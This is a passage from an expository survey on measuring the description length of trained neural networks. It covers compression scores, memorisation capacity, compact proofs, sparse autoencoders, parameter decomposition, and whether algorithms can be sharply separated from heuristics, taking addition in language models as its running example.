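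In all 100 image models studied, which had up to 100 million weights, the leading digits of the weights had more structure than random digits. The last digits looked random. In five of the models, most of the structure was in the first five of 16 digits, and rounding the weights to 4 to 6 bits reduced accuracy only slightly. This supports the assumption that rounding removes mostly noise.

The QuBD score rose when a network began to overfit. During grokking on a task modulo 97, the score stayed high until the network generalised, then fell. Mehendale and Chopra observed the same order of events.

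A QuBD score depends on which blocks occur and how often, but not on where they are. Nobody could rebuild the weights from that information, so the score, unlike a file size, is not the length of a usable description. The score is also less sensitive for big networks. There are only 65,536 possible blocks of 4 × 4 digits, and an array of about 3 million random digits would already contain 95% of them, so beyond that size more weights mostly change the counts. Laying out the weights in a different order can also change the score. For ResNet-18, an image model, this raised the score for some digits by up to 12.5 percentage points without changing the network.

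A successful network can have a high QuBD score. In a separate check, a trained network with 86% accuracy had a score of 95.5%.

### How much a language model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use compression to measure how much a model has stored about its training data. Let x be a text, θ̂ the trained model, and θ a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts. The unintended memorisation of x is

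H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

H(x | θ) is the length of the shortest description of x for a reader who has the reference model θ, and H(x | θ, θ̂) is the length for a reader who also has the trained model θ̂. Suppose the training data include the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A trained model that gives the right value may have calculated it rather than memorised it. If the reference model can also calculate it, both lengths are short, and the difference between them is small.

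Morris and colleagues estimate these lengths by log loss. For a reader with both models, they use the higher of the two probabilities.

One experiment measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or some 35,700 sequences.

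Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the sequences. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion 16-bit weights could hold about 720 copies of the addition table, rather than the 3,200 it could hold if it used all 16 bits.

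When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to generalise. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, but a lack of capacity can't explain grokking in modular arithmetic. The one-layer network of DeMoss and colleagues could store about 814,000 bits at this rate, while the answers to its training equations take only 17,400 bits. *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* attributes grokking to competition between how fast a network memorises and how fast it generalises, both of which depend on its number of parameters.

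### Precision and redundancy

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* gives a theoretical reason why rounding reveals complexity. It uses singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Consider all the settings with a loss within ε of the trained network's. If they fill a large volume, even a coarse grid has a point among them, so specifying a good enough setting takes few bits. For small ε, the number of bits is roughly

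λ log₂(1/ε),

where λ is the learning coefficient. A parameter adds 1/2 to λ if the loss grows with the square of any change to it, and nothing if changing it has no effect.

The study tested this on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For many training checkpoints, it found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ. Both increased as training went on, so the models became harder to compress.

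Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found the opposite for Pythia-1B, whose QuBD score fell during training. The results probably differ because the two methods treat random digits in the weights differently. QuBD counts the random digits of the initial weights as complexity, and training replaces some of them with structure. Rounding within a loss tolerance discards random digits that don't affect the loss, so a model that has learned more from its text needs more bits.

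The online essay *Simple versus Short* argues that λ also differs from the length of a program. Its example is a universal computer that has a small probability x of misreading a symbol of its program each time it reads one. If one misreading spoils the output, the chance of a wrong output is roughly proportional to x. If the program can correct one error, a wrong output requires two misreadings, and the chance is proportional to x².

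Suppose the loss is the square of that chance and must stay below 1/10,000. Ignoring constant factors, x must be below 0.01 without error correction and below 0.1 with it. Specifying x that precisely takes about 6.6 bits without error correction and 3.3 with it. So two programs of the same length can have different values of λ, and the one that corrects errors counts as simpler.

A Turing machine can correct errors by running the same program three times and taking a majority vote, which takes more time but adds hardly any length. A transformer has no such loop, so it would need three copies of the relevant weights. In the example, three copies at 3.3 bits take 9.9 bits, while a single precise copy takes 6.6. The file may grow by more than that, because DeMoss and colleagues use one Δ for the whole network, so they can't round the copies more coarsely than the rest. A compressor like bzip2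 is also unlikely to detect the repetition if the copies differ slightly or have their neurons in a different order. A network with a simple method and two backups may therefore have a larger file than a network without backups.

The essay suggests that "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another fails, may be an example of such error correction. But its argument is about an idealised statistical learner and leaves open whether ordinary training favours error correction.

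### Separating one task from the rest

A file's size reflects everything a network does, which is a serious problem when testing how a language model does one task, such as addition. At 4 bits per weight, Llama3-8B takes about 32 billion bits. If it replaced its 3,200 addition heuristics with the digit-by-digit procedure, the file would shrink by 127,000 bits, or 0.0004%.

A researcher could instead apply the tolerance to addition alone and let the compressor damage everything else. This would remove most of the model, but the 3,200 neurons that remain have about 39 million weights. Even at one bit per weight, they would take nearly eight times as many bits as the table for sums up to 1,000.

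In small networks trained on a single task, compression can help distinguish memorisation from generalisation, although testing the network on new examples is more direct. There is no evidence that compression can distinguish heuristics from an algorithm. None of these studies compressed two networks that solve the same task, one with heuristics and the other with a general procedure.

Such an experiment could easily give the wrong answer. The 54 rules for comparing numbers use about as few weights as any network for that task can. A network that compares the digits in order needs extra weights to identify which digit determines the answer, so its compressed file would probably be larger. The measure of Morris and colleagues can't distinguish the two networks either, because it uses only output probabilities, which are the same for networks that compute the same function.

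File size doesn't even reliably identify a lookup table, since the weights of the lookup network for addition compress to 872 bits.

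## Measuring the length of an explanation of a trained network

The weights of the lookup network have a short description, but checking from those weights that the network adds correctly still requires going through 501,501 neurons. An explanation that saves most of this work must capture some structure in the network. Researchers have therefore tried to measure explanations themselves, either by how much checking they save or by their length in bits.

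### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof that it reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks started from different random weights and averaged 99.92% accuracy on the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

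Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain calculation on the weights never gives more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Carrying out the calculation on a particular network then gives a number b, and

accuracy ≥ b.

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in its calculation, because the record of that calculation takes up nearly all of the proof.

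Two extreme proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Stating that the accuracy is at least zero requires no computation, but it is useless. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to guarantee a high accuracy with far fewer operations than running every input.

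These networks have a simple explanation. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. If the input contains 10 and 7, the 10 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 7, so the network nearly always outputs the largest number.

One proof uses only how the parts of the network fit together. If the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, therefore has to check roughly 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. Shorter proofs also use the fact that the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. An ordinary ablation might replace the small remaining part of the scores with its average, but a proof has to assume whatever values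 would do the most harm.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper check of the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives the paper's measure of how much the explanation leaves open. The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the number of values that someone would still have to read off from the network after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Without any assumptions, they would need a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs. That is 2³⁰, or about a billion values, the size of the full input-output table of scores. The cubic proof assumes that the scores come from five smaller tables with 12,800 entries in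 total, which rounds to 2¹⁴.

The network has only 8,320 weights, fewer than the number of unexplained dimensions in the cubic proof, so unexplained dimensionality is not the length of the shortest description. The weights are a shorter list than the five tables, but finding the accuracy from them requires multiplying them out.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that proofs requiring less computation generally gave weaker guarantees. For the same amount of computation, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A weak guarantee can therefore reveal a gap in an explanation that looks convincing in ablation experiments.

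A weak guarantee can also result from small errors that have no pattern. When three of the matrices behind the attention scores were simplified separately, the proof had to assume that the three errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors seem to cancel in practice, but there may be no short explanation of why.

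Longer inputs were less of a problem. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy.

Proof length distinguishes a stored table from both heuristics and procedures, but not heuristics from procedures. The network that compares two numbers with 54 rules can be proved correct by checking that each of its 54 weights equals a digit times its place value. Its two scores then equal the two numbers, so it is right on all 999,000 pairs. A network that compares digits in order could have a similarly short proof. A proof for the lookup network has to cover a separate neuron for every sum, so it is not much shorter than trying every sum.

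The 3,200 addition heuristics in Llama3-8B would probably do worse than the 54 rules. Their effects are approximate, so a proof would have to allow for the possibility that thousands of small errors all push towards a wrong answer. The proof might guarantee almost nothing, even for a model that gets 97% of the sums right.

### Later proofs

Wu and colleagues later applied the method to group operations, which combine two elements of a set into a third, as addition modulo 113 does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that Wu and colleagues pointed out a contradiction between two earlier explanations for the same task, one by Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Stander and colleagues. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues also showed that a more detailed explanation gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

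In all this work, someone had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The crosscoder study looks for a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations, at many layers at once, as a sum of a few features from a shared dictionary. The proposed proof replaces the real activations with this reconstruction and keeps track of the error from layer to layer:

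error after layer l ≤ K × (error before layer l) + new error.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each of four layers adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the error grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. For real language models, the bound on the final error is too large to guarantee anything about the full model, though the bound does guarantee something within a single MLP layer.

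Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof would be simple if one feature determined each neuron's activation, but several usually contribute. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron on average. Adding a penalty for interactions when training the crosscoder raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

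With a stronger penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the performance of a layer's reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looked similar in models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. So the penalty appears to scale, but there is still no way to get a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

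### The bits in a dictionary of features

Other methods count bits more directly. A sparse autoencoder does for a single layer what a crosscoder does for several. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat it as a two-part message. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then a code for each token that states which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, the code for one token takes at most about

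L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

They apply this to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Its activations at one layer are 768 numbers per token, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. An existing autoencoder with 25,000 features uses 65 of them on a typical token, so the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. The code is lossy, and the reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

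Most sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features, as a stand-in for being easy to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this stand-in fails at the extreme. A dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They put its code at 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. The autoencoder's code is still shorter than the dictionary's, though by much less than they report.

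Even the corrected comparison leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Suppose the extreme dictionary has one entry for each token in a dataset of a billion tokens. Identifying an entry then takes only 30 bits, far fewer than 1,405, but the dictionary contains a complete copy of the activations.

| Description of a billion tokens' activations | Codes, in trillions of bits | Dictionary, in trillions of bits | Total, in trillions of bits |
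|---|---|---|---|
| Activations written out | 5.4 | none | 5.4 |
| 25,000 features | 1.4 | 0.0001 | 1.4 |
| One entry per token | 0.03 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The dictionary with one entry per token gives by far the shortest description of each token, but it saves nothing once its own length is counted. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that an ordinary dictionary has a fixed size, so with enough data the codes make up most of the total length. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the dictionary saves more length than it adds after about 34,000 tokens.

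They also tested the method on autoencoders that reconstructed pictures of handwritten digits equally well but used different numbers of features. When many features were active at once, each stood for a tiny part of a digit, and when very few were active, they resembled whole digits copied from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

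Counting bits can also discourage an autoencoder from splitting one feature into several. Suppose two independent properties are each present half the time. With one feature per property, an average of 1 feature is active, and the code takes 2 bits. The autoencoder could instead have three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". This is sparser, with an average of 0.75 features active, but encoding the three separately takes 2.43 bits. The split does save bits when the properties nearly always occur together.

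However, all these bits describe the activations, not the steps that produce them. A researcher could know every feature in two successive layers without knowing how the network computes the second from the first.

### Taking the weights apart

A different approach is to look for a short description of the weights that a network uses. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights as a sum of components, each with a value for every weight. They train the components so that together they add up to the original weights, a few are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each one is simple.

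"Interpretability in Parameter Space" presents its method as minimising the description length of the components used on each input. In practice, the training keeps the number of active components small and penalises the rank of their matrices as a stand-in for length, instead of counting bits.

The method recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third could spread a single function over several layers. The method did not decompose the biases, but treated them as one extra component that was always active. None of the conditions penalized the total number of components.

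In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. To save memory, they split each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each a column multiplied by a row. A second network estimates how much each part matters at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Parts that don't matter should be removable, completely or partially and in any combination, without changing the output.

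Training tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones, because there are far too many to try them all. This search gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition. It left 9,972 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them (2.1%) mattered at any one position. The decomposition covered the 24 matrices in the attention layers and MLPs, but not the matrices that encode the input tokens or convert the final activations into scores.

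The model's loss on new text was 2.72 with all the parts included, compared with 2.71 for the original. The loss rose to 2.94 when only the parts that mattered at each position were used, a level the original reached after about 12% of its training. So the shorter description leaves out a good deal of what the model learned.

The decomposition is also fragile when parts that supposedly don't matter are removed. When a search for damaging combinations of these parts took 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output and the altered one was 0.83. With 320 steps, it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Unused parts can each add a little noise to the output, which normally cancels out. A search can change the answer by removing only the parts whose noise pushes in one direction,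 even if the description of the active parts is good.

### Short on each input or short in total

A description can be short for each input but long when it has to cover all of them. In the lookup network for addition, identifying the one neuron that a given sum uses takes 19 bits, but describing all the stored sums takes about 5 million bits.

Heuristics can have the same property. Suppose that only 25 of the 3,200 heuristics in Llama3-8B matter for any one sum. At 40 bits each, those 25 take 1,000 bits to describe, the length assumed for the whole digit-by-digit procedure. The same 1,000 bits describe the procedure for every sum, but different sums use different heuristics, and describing all 3,200 takes 128,000 bits. A researcher who explained one sum at a time would find the two networks equally simple.

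In the language model's decomposition, identifying 205 parts out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits per position if the reader already has the parts. But each part of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and each part of an MLP matrix has 3,840, so all 9,972 parts together have between 15 and 38 million numbers. The matrices they replace have 28 million. At the same precision, the full list of parts is therefore at least about half as long as the weights it explains, and may be longer.

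The training even encourages some parts to split. One of its penalties grows roughly as

f × log₂ f,

where f is the number of positions at which a part matters. A part that matters at 1,000 positions has a penalty of about 9,970, while two parts that each matter at 500 have a combined penalty of 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues want to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to share a part, and they justify the formula by precision. An error in a part that the network uses often does more damage overall, so its numbers need more bits. But the additional part needs its own row and column, which no term in the objective charges for. The penalty can therefore shorten the description of each input and lengthen the full list.

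A decomposition could amount to a lookup table, with a separate set of weights invented for every text in the training data and chosen to give the right output on that text. Each text would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The requirement that unused components be removable in any combination rules this out, because leaving some of the invented components switched on would disturb the output on other texts.

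The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of separate inputs. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, a researcher could keep adding texts until the explanation covers the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

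A robust decomposition can still have a long total description. A network that is a lookup table passes the robustness test easily, because the neuron for 3 + 4 does nothing on any other sum. Its decomposition would be faithful, robust and as sparse as possible, but it would have 501,501 components.

Counting the distinct parts a network uses as the set of inputs grows would be more informative. If the network applies one procedure to every sum, the count should level off almost immediately. If it uses heuristics, the count should keep rising until all 3,200 have appeared, and if it uses a lookup table, the count should rise with every new sum. A language model does many things besides arithmetic, so this test would require a decomposition for additions alone. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a subset of its data to save work, which could also work here. No study that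 decomposes weights has yet examined the addition heuristics or Othello-GPT.

Even a complete list of a network's parts would not describe its whole computation. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that interpretability should look for short descriptions of the steps by which a network turns its input into an output. These steps include the non-linear functions in its neurons, where several parts can interact. The number of weights used on an input is only a proxy for the length of such a description. They also say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple one part's computation is, and that they have no reason to think their penalties are the best choice.

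### Explanations built from parts

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define the length of an explanation for any way of dividing a network into parts. A compositional explanation describes each part, and these descriptions, together with the connections between the parts, explain the whole. As in any two-part code, the total length is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections it needs. They call the first term complexity and treat the second as a measure of faithfulness, but they don't minimise the sum. Researchers who study a trained network have all its weights, without measurement noise, so they can decide how much error to accept and then look for the least complex explanation within that limit. The limit applies to each part separately, so a reader must be able to reconstruct what each part does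 from its description, to within a tolerance ε. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" would be true but wouldn't let the reader do this.

The length of an explanation in human language depends on who reads it, which makes it hard for a computer to minimise. Gauderis and colleagues replace this length with a surrogate, a measure of the network's own parts and connections that is never smaller than the complexity they want to reduce. A program can then rearrange the network into simpler parts that compute the same function, which they call compressive refinement. They prove that, under certain conditions, compressing the parts guarantees a more concise explanation. In their view, this explains why sparsity and similar shortcuts often lead to explanations that people can follow.

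Small errors in the parts may grow when the parts work together, as they did in the proofs of Gross and colleagues. A limit on each part's error therefore doesn't directly give a limit on the error of the whole.

The other difficulty is that the refinement step can change how the network works as long as its outputs stay the same. An ideal refinement of the lookup network for addition would replace 501,501 neurons with a small adder. The explanation of the adder would be short and faithful to every part of it, but it would describe a new network. The explanation would apply to the original only if the refinement also preserved the results of interventions on the original's neurons. Gauderis and colleagues let researchers measure error on interventions as well as on ordinary data, but doing so makes the test stricter and the explanation longer.

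### Several explanations of the same network

All these measures rank explanations, so they could help when more than one explanation fits. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly found multiple explanations that fit the tiny networks they trained on logical functions such as XOR. With one method, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the outputs and then worked out which logic gate each neuron implements. With the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate values.

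Neither gave a unique answer. Besides the competing circuits and algorithms, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, because a neuron's activation is a number and the researcher decides which values count as 1 and which as 0. Reversing that choice for the output turns an AND gate into a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.

Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't always break the tie. There are at least two natural ways to compute XOR for two inputs A and B, and which one is shorter depends on how one counts the gates:

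| Method | NOT is free | NOT counts as a gate | Only NAND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| (A and not B) or (B and not A) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If NOT gates are free, the two methods are equally long. In the other two columns, one method is shorter, but which one depends on the description language, not on the network. Length also can't settle where an algorithm is located if it fits two different pairs of neurons equally well, because naming either pair takes the same number of bits.

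Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that measures of simplicity can also conflict. For example, the lookup network is far more complicated than the 54 rules for comparing numbers when measured by number of entities, but the program that generates the network is slightly shorter than the list of rules.

They also propose preferring explanations that are hard to vary, which means that no small change improves

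log(accuracy) − complexity.

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data, so this is the two-part code with its sign reversed. Both methods for XOR predict every output correctly, and changing a single gate in either would usually make some outputs wrong. An explanation can therefore be hard to vary even if it isn't the only one that fits the data.

The shortest explanation can mislead even when explanations differ greatly in length. If a network contains two circuits that can each compute XOR on their own, describing the smaller one is enough to reproduce the network's outputs. A researcher who relied on that description would expect the network to fail without the smaller circuit, but the larger one would still compute XOR. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues could also miss the larger circuit, because changing it doesn't affect the output while the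 smaller one is intact.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether explanations need to be unique. One could require only that they predict what the network does and how it responds to changes. By that standard, a researcher can use either of two explanations if they make the same predictions for every intervention of interest. When their predictions differ, as they would for removing the smaller circuit, the researcher can carry out the intervention to choose between the explanations.

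## Whether the criterion gives a sharp division or a continuum

The criterion sets no cut-off between an algorithm and a collection of heuristics, so researchers could agree on every prediction about a network, and on the length of its shortest known description, and still disagree about whether that length makes it an algorithm.

### From a table to a program in small steps

For a finite task, one can turn the table into a short program through a series of small changes. For example, a table for addition with sums up to 1,000 can have 1,001 rows, one for each value of the first number. The row for 0 has 1,001 answers, and the row for 1,000 has one. One can replace the row for 0 with the rule "if the first number is 0, add 0 to the second", then the row for 1 with "if the first number is 1, add 1", and so on. Each rule takes 20 bits, 10 for the first number and 10 for the amount to add. When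 no rows are left, a general rule ("add the first number to the second") can gradually replace the separate rules.

| Description | Length in bits | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 5.0 million | 100% |
| 100 rules and 901 rows | 4.05 million | 81% |
| 500 rules and 501 rows | 1.26 million | 25% |
| 900 rules and 101 rows | 69,000 | 1.4% |
| 1,001 rules | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| General rule for first numbers below 500, and 501 separate rules | 10,300 | 0.2% |
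| General rule only | 256 | 0.005% |

(Except in the last line, these lengths leave out a short program that reads the rows and rules.)

Replacing a row with a rule shortens the description by at most 0.2% of the table's length. If the cut-off is 1% of the table's length, the description first counts as an algorithm when it gets its 922nd rule, which takes it from 1.01% to just under 1%. That rule changes only how the description handles inputs whose first number is 921.

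These descriptions all give the same answers, so they form a series of mechanisms for one function, which has a 256-bit description. Filling the remaining rows with random answers instead of sums gives a series of different functions. A function that adds when the first number is below 500 and gives fixed random answers otherwise almost certainly has no description much shorter than 1.25 million bits. Smaller steps are possible because specifying one wrong answer adds only about 29 bits to the one-line program.

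The two ends of the series are still very different, even though the change between them is gradual. But anyone who sorts networks into two groups by description length has to choose a cutoff, because the lengths themselves don't provide a natural one.

### What happens as the numbers get longer

The case for a sharp division rests on considering inputs of every size. A fixed program can add numbers of any length, while a lookup table needs a hundred times as many entries each time both numbers get one digit longer.

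Sets of heuristics can grow in more than one way. One possible set for addition has a rule for each range of ten sums and a rule for each pair of last digits. For 27 + 48, the rule for sums from 70 to 79 raises the scores of ten answers, and the rule for last digits 7 and 8 raises the score of every answer ending in 5, so 75 is the only answer that both rules raise.

Another set of rules uses remainders. One of them is "if both numbers leave remainder 6 when divided by 7, raise the score of every answer that leaves remainder 5". The set has similar rules for the divisors 2, 3 and 5. Exactly one rule per divisor applies to each sum, so the right answer has its score raised four times. Any other number with the same four remainders differs from the right answer by a multiple of 210. Two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so no wrong answer can have its score raised four times. Adding longer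 numbers requires rules for more prime divisors.

The table below gives each method's length in bits for two numbers of up to k digits. These lengths are based on assumed values of 40 bits per heuristic, as before, and 1,000 bits for the digit-by-digit procedure.

| k | Input-output table | Ranges and last digits | Remainders | Digit-by-digit procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 4,080 | 1,520 | 1,000 |
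| 2 | 76,000 | 4,800 | 3,480 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 11 million | 12,000 | 8,320 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1.4 billion | 84,000 | 15,080 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 800 million | 62,240 | 1,000 |

For single digits, the table is the shortest description. Each extra digit makes the table more than 100 times as long. The set with ranges eventually becomes ten times as long with each extra digit, while the set with remainders grows a little more slowly than the cube of k.

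This gives a division that needs no chosen cut-off, based on whether the length stays below some limit however large k gets. The written-out heuristics grow without limit, as the table does, although the set with remainders grows far more slowly. But both sets follow a scheme, so a short loop could print their rules for any k, much as one program prints every circuit in a uniform family. If we measure the loop instead of the rules it prints, both sets stay below a limit, as the procedure does. Growth therefore separates rules that follow a scheme from rules that don't, rather than heuristics from procedures.

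### A trained network has only one size

The growth test is hard to apply to a trained network. If the network accepts numbers of any length, its weights are a fixed-length description, so it passes automatically, even if its answers to long sums are wrong. If it accepts only a limited range of numbers, the table is finite, so there is no growth to measure.

The heuristics in language models have such a limit. Nikankin and colleagues studied answers that fit in one token (numbers up to 1,000 in the Llama models and up to 520 in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B). The models generate longer answers one token at a time. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that tokenize each digit separately might work differently.

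One option is to give the same network longer and longer inputs and see whether it uses the same parts. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, did this for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They sorted additions into 64 classes by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers, and tested 1,000 problems per class. They used activation patching to measure how much each attention head contributed to the right answer in each class.

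They call a model algorithmically stable if

ρ(circuit for t, circuit for t′) ≤ ε

for every pair of classes t and t′, where ρ measures how different two circuits are. Gemma-2-2b did not look stable. Its important heads differed between three groups of problems: those with two numbers of equal length, those where one number has a single digit, and the rest. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. The circuits for the rest seemed to combine heads from the other two groups, so the model doesn't start afresh for every class.

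Sun and colleagues call their evidence for sharp transitions preliminary. The number of transitions depends on ε, so this definition also requires choosing a cut-off. They compared only attention heads, although the addition heuristics in other models are in the MLPs. A model that uses different heads for different lengths could still be running one procedure, if some of those heads only find the right digits in a longer prompt. A growth test would have to count the new rules each extra digit requires.

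The other option is to train a series of networks on increasingly long numbers. A researcher would need networks that are accurate at every size, a complete description of each in the same language, and the same tolerance for errors. Nobody seems to have done this. The series would also need to include more than a few sizes, because the two sets of heuristics in the table differ in length by less than a factor of 1.5 at three digits and by a factor of more than 10,000 at eight.

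Theorists already study such series. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an idealised kind of learning in which transformers trained on increasingly long inputs converge to the same underlying algorithm. Theorists express these algorithms in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count the input positions that meet a condition and compare the counts.

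C-RASP predicts fairly well which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns that a C-RASP program can recognise and fell steadily for the others.

According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), a transformer can represent a task outside C-RASP at any single input length, but longer inputs are likely to require a bigger model or larger weights. The paper lists addition among the tasks that transformers have difficulty extending to longer inputs. So a procedure whose description stays at 1,000 bits in Python may need a longer and longer description in a transformer as the inputs grow.

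Good results up to some length don't show whether a network runs an algorithm or a collection of heuristics. A program that adds correctly and one that drops every carry beyond the hundredth digit agree on all numbers of up to 100 digits. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) defines the length needed to tell such programs apart as the smallest n such that any two programs of complexity at most α that compute different functions disagree on some input of length n or less. Limiting complexity helps because a program that changes its behaviour at the hundredth digit has to encode the number 100.

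For one restricted version of C-RASP, the paper gives a formula that bounds how long the training examples must be. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no program can compute such a bound for the full language. This leads to strange predictions about parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). C-RASP can express a restricted version of parity for every k, so the theory predicts success on each version but does not give the training length required.

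### Bends and jumps

A single network could also have a natural boundary, such as a sharp bend in the curve of error against description length. Kolmogorov's structure function has such a bend for the adding network whose mistakes have no pattern.

For real networks, the nearest evidence is about the number of components, not the number of bits. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the faithfulness of the Llama3-8B circuit against the number of attention heads in it. For addition, subtraction and division, six heads were enough for an average faithfulness of 97%, and the researchers added no more. Multiplication needed 20 heads to pass 90%. These curves show that a few heads matter much more than the others, but they don't show how long a description of those heads would be, because each head has millions of weights.

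A bend can also result from the choice of axes. If the error is 1/L, where L is the description length, the curve drops steeply and then flattens on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Doubling the length halves the error everywhere on the curve, so the apparent bend doesn't correspond to any special length.

He and colleagues show how a threshold can create jumps. They define circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set that carries the answer in more than a share τ of trials. If τ is 95% and the best pair of heads succeeds in 95.1% of trials, the size is 2. If the pair's success rate falls to 94.9%, the size becomes 3 or more. They measured circuit size in GPT-2 small and in five models that differ only in their random starting weights. The task was to complete sentences with the right name, and all six models were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate. At a threshold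 of 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the size went from 2 to 3 and back during the second half of training, while accuracy did not change.

Near the threshold, it also takes more interventions to determine which side a network is on. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the network's distance from the threshold, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

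An abrupt change during training looks more promising as a dividing line, because nobody has to choose where it occurs, but the best-known case, grokking, seems to develop gradually. The drop in compressed size that accompanies grokking suggests that the network replaces one kind of solution with another. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary of the work on modular addition, this happens in three phases. The network first memorises, then builds the trigonometric circuit while the stored answers are still in place, and finally removes the stored answers. Accuracy on new examples jumps only in the last phase, when the circuit already exists.

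Counting an answer as correct only when every digit is right can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a network's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all eight digits of an answer right rises from 0.4% to 43%, assuming the digits are independent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) raises a related doubt about plots that show training steps on a logarithmic scale, and argues that seeing a transition on a linear scale would be better evidence that it is real.

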